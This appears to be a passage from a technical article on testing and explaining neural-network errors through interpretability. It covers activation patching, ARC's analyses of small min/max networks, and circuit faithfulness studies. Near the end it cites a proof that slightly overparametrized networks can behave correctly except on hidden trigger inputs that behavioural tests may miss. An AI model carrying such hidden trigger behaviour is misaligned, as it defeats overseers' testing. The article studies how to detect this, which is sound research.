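Their controls are worth copying. Patching every layer at once should repair nearly every failure, and if it doesn't, the patching procedure is unreliable. It repaired 100% of failures in Phi-3.5 and 90% in Llama-3-8B, but only 60% in Gemma-2-9B, so they treated Gemma's results as exploratory. They also patched in random noise. In Qwen2.5-14B, patching a layer in the first third of the network repaired 73% of failures on average, but random noise repaired 20.5%, so only about 53 percentage points of the effect can be credited to the clean activity.

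Patching helped most in early layers, but adapters placed there as a permanent repair did the most harm on mathematics problems. They altered everything that later layers computed, including on clean inputs that the model had handled correctly. Patching an early layer likewise improves the input to all later layers, so a successful patch shows that clean activity at that point can restore the correct answer, but not that the layer's weights are faulty.

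In many transformers, the first token receives a large share of attention even though it carries little meaning, a pattern known as an attention sink. Salvatore and colleagues found that disrupting layers with strong sinks reduced GPT-2's recall of a whole list of words, most of all at the start. The same disruption had no significant effect on the control task, which was to recall only the last few words. As a second control, they disrupted attention to other positions, which did only local damage. These results link the sinks to recall of the whole list, although disrupting entire layers could affect much else.

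### Explanations that predicted errors

Quirke and Barez used an internal analysis of their addition network to predict, correctly, that it would handle 45 + 55 but fail on 445 + 555. This prediction is more informative than "large carries are hard" because it identifies which of two very similar sums the network will get right. The later two-layer networks succeeded, as one would expect if the first network lacked a step, though an extra layer changes much else too.

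ARC derived the error rate of the 10-parameter network, which finds the smaller of two numbers $x_0$ and $x_1$. Rescaling the network's two neurons so that their input weights are +1 and −1 makes the calculation easier to follow without changing any answer.

After the first number, one neuron holds $x_0$ if it is positive, and the other holds $-x_0$ if $x_0$ is negative. Take the case where $x_0$ is positive. After the second number, the neurons hold

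$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - a\,x_0), \qquad n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(c\,x_0 - x_1),$$

where $a$ and $c$ come from the recurrent weights, with $a$ at most 1 and $c$ at least 1. The output weights make $n_1$ favour place 0 and $n_2$ favour place 1.

If $x_1$ is greater than $c\,x_0$, only $n_1$ is active, and the network correctly answers that $x_0$ is smaller. If $x_1$ is less than $a\,x_0$, only $n_2$ is active, and the network correctly chooses $x_1$. Errors are possible only between these limits, where both neurons are active. There, the score for place 1 minus the score for place 0 is

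$$\Delta = a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1,$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are combinations of the recurrent and output weights. The network should change its answer where $x_0 = x_1$, but it does so where $a_0 x_0 = a_1 x_1$. In the trained network, $a_0$ and $a_1$ agree to about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048. Negative values of $x_0$ lead to the same form with slightly different coefficients.

Now plot each pair of numbers as a point. The correct boundary is the diagonal line through the origin, and the network's boundary has a slope that differs from the diagonal's by one part in 2,048. At 45 degrees, a small change in slope tilts a line by half that amount, or 1/4,096 of a radian. This produces two thin wedges, one where both numbers are positive and one where both are negative. Two independent normal numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the wedges' share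 of a full circle:

$$\frac{2 \times 1/4096}{2\pi} = \frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

This is very close to the measured rate. ARC notes that random sampling would take tens of thousands of inputs to estimate the accuracy as precisely.

The derivation also identifies a repair, which is to make $a_0$ and $a_1$ equal. ARC built a version by hand that does this by setting every weight to +1 or −1, and it makes no errors. A more targeted test would change only the output weights, just enough to bring $a_0$ and $a_1$ closer together and check that the wedges shrink by the calculated amount.

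An explanation could also reach the right number by listing every detail of the weights, so ARC counts how much unexplained coincidence the explanation relies on. ARC calls this surprise accounting and measures it in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a coin toss coming out a particular way. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights added 14 bits, comparing coefficients in the easy regions added 4, and the two near-equalities added about 22. ARC's criterion for a full understanding is that the total is close to the amount of selection that training applied, and it considers the total here, about 40 bits, plausibly close.

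### Five neurons in the 432-parameter network

ARC has not managed this for the 432-parameter network, but it has worked out roughly what five of the 16 neurons compute. The values of neurons 2 and 4 add up to approximately the largest number so far. If their sum is $M$ before a new number $x$ arrives, then afterwards neuron 2 holds approximately $M$ and neuron 4 holds approximately $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - M)$, which is the amount by which $x$ exceeds $M$, or zero if it doesn't. For example, after the numbers 0.3, −1.2, 0.8 and 2.1, neuron 2 holds about 0.8 and neuron 4 about 1.3, which add up to 2.1.

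Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on these two. After the tenth number, neuron 2 holds the largest number excluding the one at place 9. Neuron 6 holds the largest excluding place 8, minus the last number, and neuron 1 holds the largest excluding place 7, minus the last number. These leave-one-out maximums are useful because removing a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. If a maximum would be negative, all these formulas use zero instead. Neuron 7 holds the overall maximum minus the last number.

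ARC used the idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand. It computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is 99% accurate, but it does not explain the trained network's errors. ARC has not matched most of the trained neurons to hand-built ones, and most of the remaining 11 have denser connections that are harder to interpret. The formulas for the first five neurons are also approximate, and ARC has not calculated how the small deviations add up over ten steps.

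Those deviations could be crucial. "It compares the two numbers" describes the 10-parameter network well, but leaves out the mismatch of one part in 2,048 that causes all of its errors. Similarly, a simple account of the 432-parameter network could explain its right answers without explaining the 4.7% it gets wrong. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as precisely as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. Matching sampling is hard because 10,000 random sequences already give the error rate to within about 0.4 points.

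### Circuits that match a model on average

In larger models, researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that is supposed to perform a task. They usually test it by disabling everything else and comparing the circuit's output with the full model's. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines a circuit's faithfulness as this comparison averaged over the task's inputs. Like average accuracy, this average can be good even when the outputs match poorly on one slice of the inputs.

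Two accurate networks can agree on most inputs without sharing any errors, which is a particular problem for anyone trying to explain errors. ARC's hand-built network and the trained one must both be right on at least 95.3 + 99 − 100 = 94.3% of random sequences, even if they never make the same mistake. A circuit offered as the cause of an error pattern should therefore reproduce the model's wrong answers on the failing inputs.

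uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from their models. One circuit completes sentences such as "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a necklace to", where the answer is "Mary". Another names the next undescribed parameter in the documentation of a computer program. The third completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a number above 41. For each task, they replaced the activity outside the circuit with activity from a different prompt, using a million pairs of prompts. The table gives the divergence between the outputs of model and circuit, where zero means identical predictions.

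| Task | Average | Exceeded by 1% of pairs | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Program parameters | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If a model is certain of an answer, a divergence of 5.15 means the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 1 in 170, and a divergence of 14.64 means about 1 in 2.3 million. The most reliable circuit was the one for years, whose top answer matched the model's in all ten of the worst cases. The test may explain part of the poor average on names, because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let the replacement prompt have a different object and place, whereas the original dataset changed only the names.

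Many of the worst cases for the names circuit involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, though they did not identify any. They also suggest that such inputs could be too rare to affect the average much. But the dataset had only eight objects, all equally common, so about a quarter of the prompts included a kiss or a necklace. The failures on these prompts would therefore be a masked weakness of the explanation rather than a rare edge case.

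A circuit's match with the model on a single input also proves little. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a small circuit can match the model on one input while computing a very different function. Adding connections can worsen the match on that input while improving it elsewhere. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring proof that the circuit's output stays within a fixed distance of the model's throughout a continuous region around each chosen input. The proof guarantees nothing outside those regions.

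Circuits can also suggest differences that do not exist. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but a circuit found with one kind of word generally worked for other kinds too. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of word also found different circuits.

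A tester who extracts one circuit from failing inputs and another from successful ones will probably find differences even if the model uses the same computation for both. To check, the tester can repeat each search several times and try each circuit on the other set of inputs. The tester must also score each circuit with only its own connections kept. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the chosen components, apparent accuracy rose by as much as 85 percentage points.

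### Internal exploration as a source of tests

Looking inside the network before the behavioural tests are finished can show which tests to run. Schröder and colleagues found the underflow by analysing ALiBi's formula, then chose tests that varied the distance to a password. Standard benchmarks would have given them little reason to do so. The addition algorithm likewise gave a reason to test carries that pass through several columns, which occur in only a small share of random sums.

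There is also a theoretical reason not to rely on behaviour alone. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) proves that giving a network slightly more capacity than its task needs, such as one extra attention head, allows exponentially many networks that behave correctly except on particular trigger inputs. Ruling them all out may take more examples than is feasible. This is a worst-case result, and training may rarely produce such networks. The paper mentions access to intermediate computations as one possible way to choose more revealing inputs.

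ARC's formulas for the 432-parameter network replace negative maximums with zero, which supports the separate check on negative second-largest numbers. They also suggest a new test, because the leave-one-out maximums that ARC identified cover only places 7, 8 and 9. If the other neurons do the same job less precisely for places 0 to 6, the network should make fewer errors when the largest number is in one of the last three places, which are three columns of the 90-cell grid. This prediction could easily be wrong, because nobody knows what most of the other neurons do.

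If the prediction holds, the tester can look for a cause. For example, the tester could set the approximate weights of neuron 1 to their ideal values and count the errors again. If imprecision in that neuron causes errors, the network should now make fewer errors on sequences with the largest number at place 7, and should still get right the sequences it got right before. Changing an unrelated neuron by the same amount should not reduce the errors in this way.
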